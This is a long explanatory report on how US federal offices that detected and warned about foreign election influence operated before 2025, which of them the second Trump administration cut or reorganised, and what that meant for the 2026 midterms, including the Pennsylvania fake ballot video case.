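# The US federal retreat from countering foreign influence and AI-assisted operations in the 2026 midterms

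## What did the October 2026 reports say, and what terms do they rest on?

After Russia's operations around the 2016 presidential election, the US federal government set up offices to detect foreign attempts to sway American voters and warn the people targeted. The second Trump administration closed or shrank most of these offices during 2025. The midterms of November 3, 2026, with control of Congress at stake, were the first nationwide federal elections since these cuts.

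On October 14, three weeks before the vote, David DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that federal cooperation with states and companies was weakening. DiMolfetta writes for Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication about federal technology. Defense One, a sister publication that covers the military, ran the same article 51 minutes later as *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (2026), so the two count as one report. Their headlines make different claims, though. Officials can observe a gap in communications directly, but concluding from it that American defenses are weaker also requires assuming that the lost communications were doing some good.

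The article claims that states and industry were getting less help from the federal government ahead of the midterms, and that AI gives foreign operatives "cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive messages." Either claim could be true without the other. If both are true, there are more deceptive messages to detect and there is less cooperation in detecting them. But a lower cost per message is not evidence that more people believe the message.

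### What the sources could know

DiMolfetta cites "sources" for the loss of cooperation. The Nextgov/FCW headline calls them officials, and Defense One's summary calls them states and industry. People in those positions can vouch for some things much better than others.

Salon's *Trump appointees asked federal cybersecurity agency to secretly acquire a voting machine* (2026), a republished ProPublica investigation, reports that several state election authorities said the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect election systems, gave them no assistance during the most critical planning stages for the midterms, and no explanation. They could hardly be mistaken about whether help arrived, but they could not tell whether CISA had any warning to give. Federal analysts might have found nothing, or they might have found something and had no staff left to alert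 them.

Technology companies know whether they still receive federal tips about suspicious accounts. They also know what their investigators find, but only on their own services. Former federal staff and contractors know how the system worked while they were part of it. Ryan Macias, an election technology expert who has consulted for CISA, told ProPublica that the agency was "literally nonexistent" in election work from 2025 through mid-September 2026. His account is strong evidence about what reached election offices, but weaker evidence about what analysts inside the government knew.

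Some of these witnesses also have something to gain. One is Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's Democratic secretary of state, who was running for governor. In OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026), she complained that states had been left to rebuild their own protective networks. Party interest probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since the Brennan Center's *Foreign Influence vs. Foreign Interference in Elections* (2026) describes dismay among current and former election officials of both major parties. Federal help had not stopped everywhere by the autumn, so "less help" describes October 2026 more accurately than "no help". DiMolfetta's *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (2026), published two weeks before the October article, reported that Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day, even as officials warned that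 staffing cuts had weakened relationships and left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources.

AI companies are better placed than state election officials to see how much effort AI-made deception takes. Steven Lee Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that OpenAI staff examined ChatGPT prompts that software had flagged as attempts to create false election texts or images, and that influence campaigns could now be "created and launched with a series of prompts." But a company that monitors its own chatbot learns little about an operation that runs a downloadable model on its own machines.

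Other reporters reached similar conclusions about federal help. Political Wire's *With Threats to Midterms, States Say Trump Isn’t Helping* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as reporting on October 4 that cuts to election security had complicated efforts to counter Russia and other adversaries. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quotes CNN's judgment, two days before the vote, that federal warning channels were at their weakest since 2016. These reporters may well have interviewed some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

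### Influence and interference

DiMolfetta writes about foreign influence, which federal agencies have defined separately from election interference since 2020. An influence operation is a coordinated, often covert effort by a foreign government or its agents to sway opinion or undermine trust. Election interference is an attack on the mechanics of voting, such as registration databases, polling places or vote counts. The Brennan Center, a voting-rights group at New York University and a critic of the administration, makes much the same distinction. US intelligence agencies do too, according to CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react*, so accepting the distinction doesn't require trusting one political side.

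A 2024 case is a fairly clear example of influence, because the money paid for opinions and an audience for them, and no voting system was involved. The Justice Department indicted two Russian nationals for laundering money through foreign shell companies to covertly fund an American company that produced content in line with Russian interests. News reports identified the company as Tenet Media, which sought to pay American media influencers.

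The standard example of interference is from 2016, when Russian intelligence agencies hacked election board infrastructure, including voter registration databases. Salon's *The next election could be less secure* (2026) reports that they compromised election systems in Illinois. The Department of Homeland Security assessed that the hackers did not get into the systems that count votes.

A fake video of ballots being destroyed is harder to classify, because it is meant to make people doubt the count but doesn't touch any real ballots. Under the definitions above it is influence, since they classify an operation by what it touches rather than by its subject. Russia pushed false content of this kind in 2024, according to John Cohen, a former Homeland Security official now at the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that works with election offices. He was speaking to the Christian broadcaster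 CBN in CBN News' *Security Expert*. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, James Lindsay likewise lists "perception hacking" as a form of influence, meaning the use of social media to question election procedures or results, including by promoting claims of imaginary interference. He wrote the piece after a conversation with Jessica Brandt, who led the intelligence community's work against foreign influence during the 2024 election.

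CBN News presents Cohen's view as a broader one, in which an adversary can interfere with an election without altering a ballot. The narrow definition also allows for this, since Lindsay counts a bomb threat as interference because it can disrupt the conduct of the election at a polling place. A video can't clear a building by itself, but it could bring so many threats down on an election office that the office stopped working. That would arguably meet the Brennan Center's definition, which depends on whether election officials and workers can do their jobs.

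Bomb threats also complicate the Brennan Center's claim that 2016 is the only confirmed instance of foreign interference in a recent US election. Cohen says that more than 100 bomb threats targeted voting locations on Election Day in 2024, and that foreign actors have coordinated such threats in recent elections. Whether 2016 is the only instance therefore depends partly on attribution, a judgment, made with stated confidence, about who is behind an operation.

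Thefts of documents are also hard to classify. The Brennan Center discusses Iran's theft and distribution of Trump campaign material in 2024 as influence, but mentions Russia's 2016 theft of Democratic Party data in answering a question about interference. Under the narrow definition, neither theft is interference, because campaign files are not part of the voting infrastructure.

The distinction has legal consequences. Interference is generally illegal under several federal laws. Influence is legally less clear because much of it is speech, and the First Amendment keeps the government from limiting what Americans say or read, whatever the source. Officials can prosecute crimes committed around the speech, as they did in the Tenet case, but their main lawful response to the message itself is to expose its foreign source. Exposure depends heavily on notification, which is a warning about a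 foreign operation that the government passes to a target, an election office, a company or the public. A gap in communications therefore weakens the government's main lawful remedy for influence operations.

The distinction between "influence" and "interference" also matters politically. Jonathan Shorman's *Congressional Dems fear Trump won't accept results of election* reported that President Trump, in a prime-time address in July 2026, called China's acquisition of 220 million voter files "sinister election meddling" and argued that the election system was exposed to hacking and foreign interference. Having voter files does not change any votes, and CBS News noted that the material Trump released did not show that Beijing had altered votes or results. The files might help a foreign government aim its messages, which would be influence. The intelligence that the White House released on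 weaknesses in voting machines concerned a possible route to interference, not an instance of it.

Three months later, after a classified briefing, Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, drew the same distinction about the midterms. He saw no sign of the capability or intent to interfere, but he did see a "pretty robust influence environment." According to The Straits Times' *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*, one of the Russian themes he mentioned was "don't trust your voting machines." Like the ballot video, that message was about election machinery that, by his account, its senders had shown no sign of being able to interfere with.

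### Why warnings have to travel

Under the Constitution, only the states and Congress set election rules, and the president has no role in running elections. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Could Interfere in Midterms, US Security Officials Fear* explains that state and local governments administer the vote, while federal agencies have traditionally supported security and responded to threats. State and local administration gives some protection against interference, because an attacker who wanted to change results nationwide would have to get into many separate systems. Shorman cites data from Verified Voting that every state except Louisiana uses paper ballots or generates some paper record of each ballot, so officials could usually check the machines against paper.

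The same arrangement makes warnings harder to deliver. The federal government is better placed than states or counties to attribute an operation to a foreign government, because it has the intelligence agencies. But the people who need that information work in thousands of state, county and municipal offices, many of them small.

Suppose the fake ballot video appears a week before an election. Officials in the county it claims to show can probably tell within hours that the ballots are not theirs, but they cannot find out who made the video. An intelligence agency might know who made it but not what the county's ballots look like. The platform, meaning the company whose service carries the video or generated it, can see the accounts or prompts involved but may not know who made the video or what the ballots look like. A convincing public correction needs at least the county's knowledge, and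 a convincing attribution needs the agency's, so somebody has to connect these organizations while voters are still watching the video.

Before 2025 several bodies shared that job:

- CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has since its creation in 2018 helped warn election offices about foreign threats, shown them how to protect polling places and rehearsed emergencies with them, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).
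- The Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC) is a voluntary threat-sharing hub for election offices, which, as Votebeat (2026) explains, Cohen's employer, the Center for Internet Security, runs, and which had federal funding until 2025.
- The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force investigated covert foreign operations and shared information with state and local officials and social media companies, in the Brennan Center's description.
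- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies.
- The Foreign Malign Influence Center, the ODNI office that Brandt directed, combined intelligence on foreign influence and coordinated notifications.
- The Election Security Group, a joint team of the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, works to disrupt foreign operations, and by 2020, the Miami Herald reports, it had widened its scope from Russia to China, Iran, North Korea and nonstate actors.
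- A small State Department office monitored foreign disinformation until the administration closed it in April 2025, as reported in Defense One's *Shuttering of State office leaves US largely defenseless against foreign influence warfare* (2025).

The Brennan Center's explainer mistakenly places the Election Security Group inside CISA. The difference matters because Cyber Command can act against a foreign operator's networks abroad, while CISA works with the people defending systems in the United States.

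The main dates run as follows:

- 2016: Russian operatives spread divisive content on social media, steal Democratic Party data and break into election systems in Illinois.
- 2017–2018: Homeland Security designates election infrastructure as critical, which opens federal cybersecurity services to states and counties, and the first Trump administration then creates CISA and the team that becomes the Election Security Group.
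- February–August 2025: Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolves the FBI task force, as recorded in the Daily Herald's *Trump administration cuts teams that fight foreign election interference*; the administration puts CISA election staff on leave, as Michigan Public (2025) reported; and ODNI announces on August 20 that it will dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center, according to Just Security.
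- September–October 2026: CISA returns to election work with a last-minute security plan, and DiMolfetta's article appears on October 14.
- November 3, 2026: Americans vote in the midterms.

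## How did federal warnings reach states and technology companies before 2025?

During the 2020 presidential campaign, two Iranian nationals made a video that threatened American voters and appeared online as if it came from the Proud Boys, an American far-right group. They had also hacked a state's voter website and used the stolen information to send voters threatening messages, so the episode involved both influence and interference. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice’s Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024) describes the government's response, so outsiders can follow this warning more or less from beginning to end.

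### From intelligence to a warning

A warning usually started with intelligence on a foreign actor. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, sets out the duties of the intelligence agencies and makes them responsible for sharing with each other what they collect. The National Security Agency can intercept foreign communications and the CIA can recruit informants abroad, neither of which a county or social network can lawfully do.

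Raw intelligence can rarely leave the government because it might expose an informant or an intercept. Another intelligence agency therefore posted staff inside the FBI to help "sanitize" reports by removing anything that would reveal sources or methods. A sanitized report could be as little as a list of account names, email addresses and internet addresses, but a company could search its own records for those.

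Justice Department policy allowed officials to expose a foreign operation publicly only if they could attribute it to a foreign government with high confidence. The FBI could support an attribution with evidence from technology companies. It could get a user's current subscriber details with a grand jury subpoena, older subscriber records with a court order under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, and the content of messages with a search warrant. The head of the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that no other intelligence agency could serve such demands on social media companies.

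Deciding whether to warn anyone was a separate step. The first Trump administration adopted a written framework for these decisions in 2019. According to C4ISRNET's *Here's the new plan for election cyberthreat notifications* (2019), officials had to consider, among other things, whether a warning would deter the operation or hurt its targets a second time. ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public* describes a later version, which worked like this:

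1. When an agency found relevant intelligence, ODNI convened a group of experts from several intelligence agencies to assess how credible it was.
2. If the intelligence held up, ODNI could pass the assessment to senior officials from those agencies and from the Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments. They judged whether to recommend a private warning or a public one.
3. The FBI or Homeland Security delivered private warnings.
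4. For a public warning, the Director of National Intelligence convened cabinet secretaries and agency heads, who decided whether to issue it, what form it would take and which agency would speak.

The Foreign Malign Influence Center ran this process after it opened in September 2022. Career officials chose which suspected activity to nominate, according to The Washington Times (2024). But most of the people at the last stage were presidential appointees. The framework barred partisan considerations but gave career staff no way to issue a public warning that the leaders didn't want.

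The framework applied to warnings that no existing rule required. If hackers broke into a county's network, the FBI and Homeland Security notified the county under older policies, without convening any of these groups. Homeland Security handled warnings about critical infrastructure, including election systems, and the FBI handled the rest.

In the Iranian case, the FBI gave technical details about the video to the social media company hosting it, which found and removed it. The FBI director and the Director of National Intelligence then announced at a press conference that Iranians had made the threats. Prosecutors later charged two Iranians, and the Treasury Department sanctioned them. The removal didn't raise the usual First Amendment problem, because the Constitution does not protect the speech of foreigners operating abroad.

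### What election offices got

States dealt mainly with CISA. Officials in five states told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that they had good relations with the FBI but fairly little contact with it about foreign influence. They also said that knowing which foreign actor was attacking their elections was not critical to their response. They wanted information that would help them secure their systems and reassure voters. Five states is a small sample, but their answers suggest that attribution mattered less to election offices than to platforms and the public.

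CISA's help was voluntary and free. It gave secretaries of state regular briefings at the secret level, according to ProPublica. Jen Easterly, its director at the time, told the Senate in *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (2024) that by May 2024 CISA sponsored more than 230 security clearances for election officials and private companies that supply election systems. She also reported that nearly 1,000 election organizations received weekly scans of their internet-facing systems for weaknesses.

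In penetration tests, which went further than scans, CISA staff tried to break into a state's system, with its permission, so that the state could fix the weaknesses they found. In tabletop exercises, officials talked through an invented crisis and worked out who would call whom. The largest in 2024 ran over four days in August (CISA, 2024). Conley, the CISA executive who oversaw election security, reports in the summary *Defending Democracy* that the exercise had more than 1,250 participants and that there were 200 exercises over the 2024 cycle.

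Many states also had Albert network sensors, which watch for suspicious traffic. When a sensor detected a possible threat, it sent the information to an operations center that the Center for Internet Security ran around the clock with federal support. Analysts there discarded false alarms and reported the real threats. In the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *2024 Voter Registration Database Security Report*, 16 of the 23 states that responded said they used the sensors.

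The EI-ISAC, which shared that operations center's work with election offices, had members in all 50 states and more than 3,700 local jurisdictions by May 2024. Besides alerts, it offered software that stopped members' computers from connecting to known malicious websites. The Center for Internet Security's *2024 was the Most Cyber-Secure Election to Date* reports that this service blocked 138,782 connection attempts. The count shows that offices used the service, but it is weak evidence of activity by foreign governments, since ordinary criminals also run malware and phishing sites.

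Federal officials sometimes warned election offices about threats the offices didn't know about. Dean Logan, who runs elections in Los Angeles County, gave the Associated Press two examples in a story carried by Newsday. In 2023, federal officials warned him that a suspicious envelope was on its way to his facilities, early enough for someone to intercept it. In 2024, they told him about a bomb threat emailed to his office that he hadn't yet seen. Neither example involved a proven foreign operation, but federal officials would have used the same relationships to warn him about one.

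### Why states insisted on confidentiality

CISA couldn't test a system or interpret an alert without learning where the system was weak. States and voting machine vendors were reluctant to share this information because an attacker could use it if it became public. ProPublica reports that cooperation became possible only after CISA promised to keep what they shared confidential, and that building trust took years.

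Election offices risked disclosing security information because they have to answer public records requests, which had increased since 2020. In CISA's *Election Infrastructure Subsector-Specific Plan* (2024), federal, state and industry representatives warned that someone could combine records from several offices to work out how one of them protected itself. Two federal programs reduced this risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts cyber threat information from state and local disclosure laws if the parties share it as the law requires. A separate program for critical infrastructure gives similar protection to material that meets its procedural requirements.

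These protections kept outsiders from demanding the material, but states still had to trust the federal government with it. A state that stopped trusting CISA could stop sharing, which would leave CISA with less information to help protect that state's systems and to warn other states.

### The FBI and the platforms

Before the 2016 election, the FBI had no effective working relationship with the major social media companies on foreign influence. After the election it offered them classified briefings, but these were of little use because few company employees had clearances. Companies also complained that agents kept asking for information and never shared any.

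In 2018 the FBI began giving companies unclassified identifiers of accounts it had tied to foreign actors, and asked for nothing in return. A company could check an account, look for others connected to it and decide whether any of them broke its rules. If it found more, it could tell the FBI that further information was available with a court order. After obtaining the order, the FBI could share the new evidence with other agencies, which sometimes led to more accounts that it could report to the companies.

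The exchanges were most frequent just before elections. In the three months before the 2020 vote, the FBI held 29 meetings with 13 companies, meeting each company separately to keep competitors out of the room. From October 27 to November 7, it also ran a channel on an encrypted messaging app with Homeland Security and seven platforms. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General examined the records and found that companies did not always act on tips. One company told the FBI it had taken no action. Another removed some accounts but left others up because they had not broken its rules.

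FBI officials described the tips as "actor-driven", meaning that they were based on who ran an account, not on what it posted. This was mostly accurate, but the FBI also shared themes and hashtags that it expected foreign operatives to use. On October 13, 2020, for example, it sent ten documents to six companies. Seven of the documents covered Iranian actors and included hashtags they might use. Sharing themes is riskier than sharing account names because Americans may be posting about the same things.

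CISA staff used to pass on posts they believed contained election disinformation so that platforms could review them, but they did not do this in the 2022 election cycle, according to CyberScoop. The FBI stopped its regular meetings with platforms in mid-2023 because of a lawsuit alleging that such contacts amounted to censorship. It began using written rules for sharing information with platforms in February 2024, and the Justice Department made its procedures public that August, according to AP's *Justice Dept. says it’s committed to sharing info about foreign election threats*. Federal contact with platforms had therefore already broken down once and partly recovered before the second Trump administration took office.

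### Disrupting operators abroad

Around the 2018 midterms, the Election Security Group's predecessor, the Russia Small Group, acted directly against the Internet Research Agency. The Russian company had flooded American social media with fake posts in 2016 and was again trying to widen political divisions.

Scott Shackelford, who studies election security at Indiana University, writes in Salon that, according to public reporting on that operation, Cyber Command temporarily cut off the company's internet access during and just after the election and sent messages directly to its operatives telling them not to interfere. More generally, the group could help deprive foreign operators of the servers and accounts they worked from. Since the details remain classified, outsiders can't tell how much difference any of this made. Operators can also rent new servers, so a disruption is more likely to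 delay a campaign at a critical moment than to end it.

Cyber Command sometimes drew on its knowledge of foreign networks to give the FBI's task force information that platforms could act on. The FBI's San Francisco office then passed this information to the companies.

### The Pennsylvania ballot video

In October 2024, much of this system responded within about a day to a video of ballots being torn up. At around 3 p.m. Eastern time on Thursday, October 24, linked accounts posted a video of a man opening what looked like mail ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania. He tore up the votes for Donald Trump and put the votes for Kamala Harris back in their envelopes. Perez, Lyngaas and colleagues (2024), in *US intelligence assesses Russian operatives behind fake video showing Pennsylvania ballots*, found that the group behind the post on X ran at least nine other accounts on various platforms.

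Residents complained about the video, and the police chief of Yardley Borough, a town named on a sticky note in it, called the county's district attorney, Jennifer Schorn. AP reports that she came out of a pretrial conference to find many calls about the video coming in. Within three hours, by about 6 p.m., the county's board of elections had announced that the video was fake.

The board could tell the video was fake without intelligence reports because the envelopes were the wrong shade of green, were glossy instead of matte, and had no return address. Pennsylvania law also forbids officials to start processing mail ballots before 7 a.m. on Election Day. Al Schmidt, Pennsylvania's top election official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that anyone with experience of mail ballots could spot the fake "a mile away", but that most people could not (*Pa., federal law enforcement are investigating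 a fake video spreading misinformation*, 2024).

The same day, the district attorney's office and the Yardley police concluded that someone had fabricated the video. The county's Republican committee also called it fake, after consulting lawyers for the Trump campaign. *Video Claiming To Show Destruction Of Trump Mail-In Ballots In Bucks County* (Payne, 2024) reproduces the statements, which show that the county had already reported the video to state authorities and the FBI. The FBI's job was to find out who had made it.

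Before the FBI announced the video's origin, Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, wrote on X on October 24 that it came from Storm-1516, a Russian network his team had tracked since 2023, according to Tuquero (2024), in *Video doesn’t show election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county*. His main evidence was that the account that first posted the video on X had also shared the first Storm-1516 story he knew of, as he explained in CyberScoop's *Pennsylvania officials rebut false voter fraud claims from home and abroad* (2024).

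On Friday CNN reported that federal investigators suspected Russia. That night, ODNI, the FBI and CISA officially attributed the video to Russians in a joint statement (Rogue Valley Times, *US says Russians made fake video of ballots being destroyed*, 2024). According to the ODNI (2024) release, intelligence agencies based their judgment on available information and earlier Russian operations. The statement came a little more than a day after the video appeared and about a day after the county debunked it.

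In this case, others spotted, debunked and publicly attributed the video before the federal government did. The government added an official judgment, which could draw on intelligence that Linvill did not have. I am wary of concluding that researchers could replace the government, since Linvill recognized an account he had been watching for more than a year, and a new network using fresh accounts would have been much harder to identify. He told the Associated Press in February 2025 that only the FBI could do some of this work.

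A quick response also had limits. Michigan Public reported that the video still circulated widely after local officials had debunked it. When the county's Republicans posted their correction on X, users asked how the county could be so sure, according to Lawfare. Two forensic experts whom Tuquero consulted saw no sign of AI in the video, and one suspected that someone had simply staged it.

### Where the system fell short

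Classification slowed warnings and limited who could receive them. The vast majority of local election officials had no security clearance, according to CISA's 2024 plan, so a secretary of state who attended a classified briefing could not repeat it to the county clerks who might need it. Seven years after Homeland Security designated elections as critical infrastructure, the plan's state and industry partners were still pressing intelligence agencies to declassify useful information faster.

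Federal services also reached some offices much better than others. CISA's *Election Security Services* explains that the agency helped only offices that asked. A small office with no technical staff may not know what to ask for. By Easterly's figures, the EI-ISAC had more than 3,700 local members, but only about 230 election organizations had its software for detecting intrusions on individual computers, and about 250 used its website-blocking service. Members often received alerts without having much protection in place. High turnover among election officials made this worse, since new officials had to learn about the services from scratch.

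The FBI's coverage of platforms was uneven too. It dealt regularly with companies around San Francisco, while the task force had occasional contact with fewer than six companies elsewhere. One company told the FBI that a foreign actor was building contacts on smaller platforms with sympathetic audiences, where the FBI was least likely to know whom to call.

Officials and lawmakers also disagreed about when to tell the public. After 2016 the FBI refused to name two Florida counties where Russians had accessed voter data, and CyberScoop reports that some lawmakers criticized the refusal. Confidentiality encourages victims to come forward, but it kept Florida voters from learning whether their county was affected.

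By 2024, critics complained more about delay. Officials took about a week on average to get from a nomination to a decision, though they could finish within 24 hours if a threat was imminent, as they said they had in 2020. Critics in the Senate called the framework a "bureaucratic nightmare". An intelligence official replied, in The Record's *Spy agencies’ foreign influence hub says it is issuing more private warnings*, that agencies should act carefully and not rush to judgment. A false accusation against a foreign government shortly before an election could mislead voters. But at the average pace, the attribution of the Pennsylvania video would have arrived on October 31, five days before Election Day.

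## Which federal programs against foreign influence were cut after January 2025?

The second Trump administration began taking this system apart in its third week. By the end of August 2025, it had closed, cut or reorganized almost every civilian office that handled warnings about foreign influence. The outcomes differed, though critics tend to call them all "dismantling". The FBI task force and the State Department office no longer exist. The EI-ISAC still runs, but without federal money. ODNI moved the Foreign Malign Influence Center's work to other units, at least on paper, and the Election Security Group may never have started work for 2026.

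| Body | Function | Action | Date | Status on November 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert influence and warned platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi dissolved it | February 5, 2025 | Abolished; the FBI says other units pursue such cases |
| CISA's election staff | Helped and warned election offices | CISA put 17 people on leave, paused election work and forced out regional advisers | From February 2025 | Back at election work since September 2026, with far fewer specialists |
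| EI-ISAC | Shared threat information among election offices | CISA ended its funding | March 2025 | Running on paid memberships |
| State Department counter-disinformation office | Tracked and countered foreign propaganda | Congress let the first office lapse; Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor | December 2024 and April 2025 | Abolished |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Combined intelligence and coordinated notifications | ODNI moved its core functions elsewhere | Announced August 20, 2025 | Two officials in other units lead the election work |
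| Election Security Group | Disrupted foreign operators abroad | No announced closure; its commander did not know whether it existed | April 28, 2026 | No public confirmation that it was active |

### The FBI and foreign-agent prosecutions

Bondi dissolved the task force on her first day as attorney general, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security*. It had about 30 people, CNN reports. Her memo did not change the FBI's investigative powers, so the bureau could still serve subpoenas and warrants on social media companies. About a year later, the FBI told CNN that its Counterintelligence Division and field offices were still working against foreign influence, including attempted election interference.

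The FBI no longer had a team whose main job was to look for these operations and tell companies about them. Current and former officials also told CNN that the memo discouraged agents from taking up cases about Russian influence on elections. That is plausible but hard to check, because there would be no record of cases that agents never opened.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people doing political work in the United States for foreign interests to disclose it. The law did not change, but in the same memo Bondi limited criminal charges under it to conduct resembling traditional espionage and told the unit that administers it to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. In the 2024 Tenet Media case, prosecutors charged both a conspiracy to violate the act and money laundering. Under Bondi's policy, they might have had only the money-laundering charge, because secretly paying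 for political commentary doesn't look much like traditional espionage.

### Two closures at the State Department

The State Department lost two offices in succession, which many accounts treat as one. The Global Engagement Center worked against foreign propaganda and released a large amount of US intelligence on Russian meddling before the 2024 election. Its authority lapsed in December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, because Congress did not renew it. The Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference office replaced it, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office in April 2025.

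CBS News correctly identifies the office Rubio closed as the successor to the Global Engagement Center. Galicia (2025), in *In the fight against foreign information manipulation*, writes that Rubio disbanded the center itself in April, and CNN also dates the center's formal closure to that month. The difference matters for assigning responsibility because Congress ended the original center and the administration ended what was left of it. Election officials probably noticed this closure less than the others because they had relied on CISA, not the State Department.

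### CISA and the threat-sharing centers

The best-known figures on CISA cover the whole agency. By CBS News' count, its staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,500 in a year, a drop of about 26 percent, somewhat less than the "third" that several outlets report. Some employees lost their jobs, while others resigned, went on leave or reached the end of contracts that CISA did not renew. The Biden administration had requested about $3 billion for the agency for fiscal year 2025. The Trump administration requested about $2.4 billion for 2026, enough for an estimated 2,649 positions.

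Most of this is weak evidence about election work, because CISA also protects dams, power plants and other infrastructure. A CBS News headline referred to "thousands of election-focused federal workers", but the outlet's own figures don't support that. CISA had far fewer election specialists, and it lost most of them. It put 17 on leave in February 2025 and paused all of its election security work. Galicia writes that it also stopped monitoring election disinformation.

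CISA had placed election advisers in its ten regional offices, where they dealt with election offices in person and directed help to local officials. The agency later forced them out and put much of the remaining experts' election work on hold, according to Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez in *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted*.

No public document lists which election services ended. Homeland Security reviewed CISA's election work in early 2025, but the agency told reporters that it did not plan to release the findings, FedScoop reports. Kristi Noem, then secretary of Homeland Security, had written to state officials in March 2025 that services would remain available during the review.

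CISA's support for election offices varied widely after that. In September 2025 the agency told California that it was leaving a task force that supported county election offices, and the state reported little or no help with its November special election. Yet OPB reports that Los Angeles County was still getting threat intelligence, network monitoring and security testing from CISA that autumn, although local governments now had to pay for some services that had been free. Mississippi's secretary of state, a Republican, confirmed that CISA had no part in his state's November elections.

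Sneed and colleagues found that officials in a handful of states did get occasional help, sometimes by not mentioning that the system they wanted checked was for elections. This suggests that CISA kept its general cybersecurity services but ended its election program. A spokesperson told CNN that the agency had issued 38 joint cybersecurity advisories since January 2025. Such advisories can help an election office protect its computers, but they don't replace an adviser who knows the office and can call it about a specific threat.

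In June 2025, a day after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, pro-Iranian hackers got into one of Arizona's election websites and put a picture of Iran's supreme leader where the candidates' photos had been. Arizona got some federal help after the attack, but state officials told CNN that CISA no longer worked with them as closely as before. CISA replied that it had given direct assistance. Both statements could be true, since an agency can respond to a break-in without keeping up the regular contact that might have produced a warning.

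By July 2026, a CISA official had told congressional staff in a closed briefing that the agency had too few people left to provide its normal election assistance before the midterms, according to a US official who spoke to Sneed and colleagues.

In March 2025 CISA cut a total of about $10 million a year from the EI-ISAC and its sister center for state and local governments, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. That was only about a third of one percent of the agency's requested budget for 2025. CISA ended its support for the EI-ISAC immediately, but it reduced its agreement with the sister center before ending it later.

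The EI-ISAC survived by charging its members. In the summer of 2026 it had members in 44 states, down from all 50 in 2024. That count overstates its reach. Some state governments bought access for all their local offices, but in other states each office had to buy its own, so a state can count as covered even if many of its counties are not.

On July 9, 2026, the White House also fired the two Democratic members of the US Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems and distributes federal election grants. The one remaining member, a Republican, resigned that month, leaving the commission empty. Its work relates more to election interference than to influence, but the departures left local officials with one fewer federal body to turn to.

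### The reorganization of ODNI

On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced a plan to shrink her office by nearly half. The office had already lost more than 500 people, or almost 30 percent of its staff, according to its fact sheet from that day. The plan was meant to save at least $700 million a year, including at least $7 million, or about one percent, from the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Employees whose positions ended were to work their last day on September 23, according to NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She’s Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office’s Staff*.

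Besides coordinating notifications, the center had looked for gaps in what the agencies were collecting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community’s Foreign Malign Influence Center*. ODNI called the center redundant, saying other units already monitored foreign attempts to influence Americans. It wrote that it would be "refocusing" the center and moving its core functions elsewhere.

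Gabbard had a legal reason to avoid the word "closing". Just Security interprets the law that authorized the center as forbidding its formal closure before 2028. Newsday says the center is due to expire at the end of 2028, and quotes Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, as saying that Gabbard was ending it "in all but name."

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which Congress passed in December 2025, includes a section on a biosecurity center that Gabbard had cut in the same plan, but no section with the Foreign Malign Influence Center in its title. The act also changed the director's responsibilities and repealed some reporting requirements, so the section titles alone aren't enough to tell whether the center's duties stayed the same.

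Most of the center's responsibilities went to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center and the National Intelligence Council, according to Route Fifty's *Feds assign two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). The counterintelligence center works against foreign spying, and the council writes assessments that combine the views of all the intelligence agencies. For months it was unclear whether anyone held the post of election threats executive, the official who leads the agencies' work on elections. In the spring of 2026 Gabbard gave the job jointly to Dave Mastro of the council and James Cangialosi of the counterintelligence center. They told congressional aides that ODNI would keep using the existing framework for notifications, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*.

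ODNI reassigned this function rather than abolishing it, but it is doubtful that the new arrangement worked as well. In March 2026, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment left out foreign threats to US elections for the first time in nearly a decade. Both units that took on the work also had other demands on them. In its fact sheet, ODNI listed security clearances, counterintelligence threats and leaks as the counterintelligence center's priorities, but not influence operations.

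Eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter told Reuters in early November 2026 that intelligence sharing had slowed during Trump's second term and had sometimes stopped. In 2025, during a dispute between Gabbard's office and the CIA, the CIA stopped co-authoring the National Intelligence Council's assessments. The council relied heavily on CIA analysts for subjects such as Russia and Iran, though the CIA still shared intelligence with it and worked on some reports. The council also lost staff, and its output slowed.

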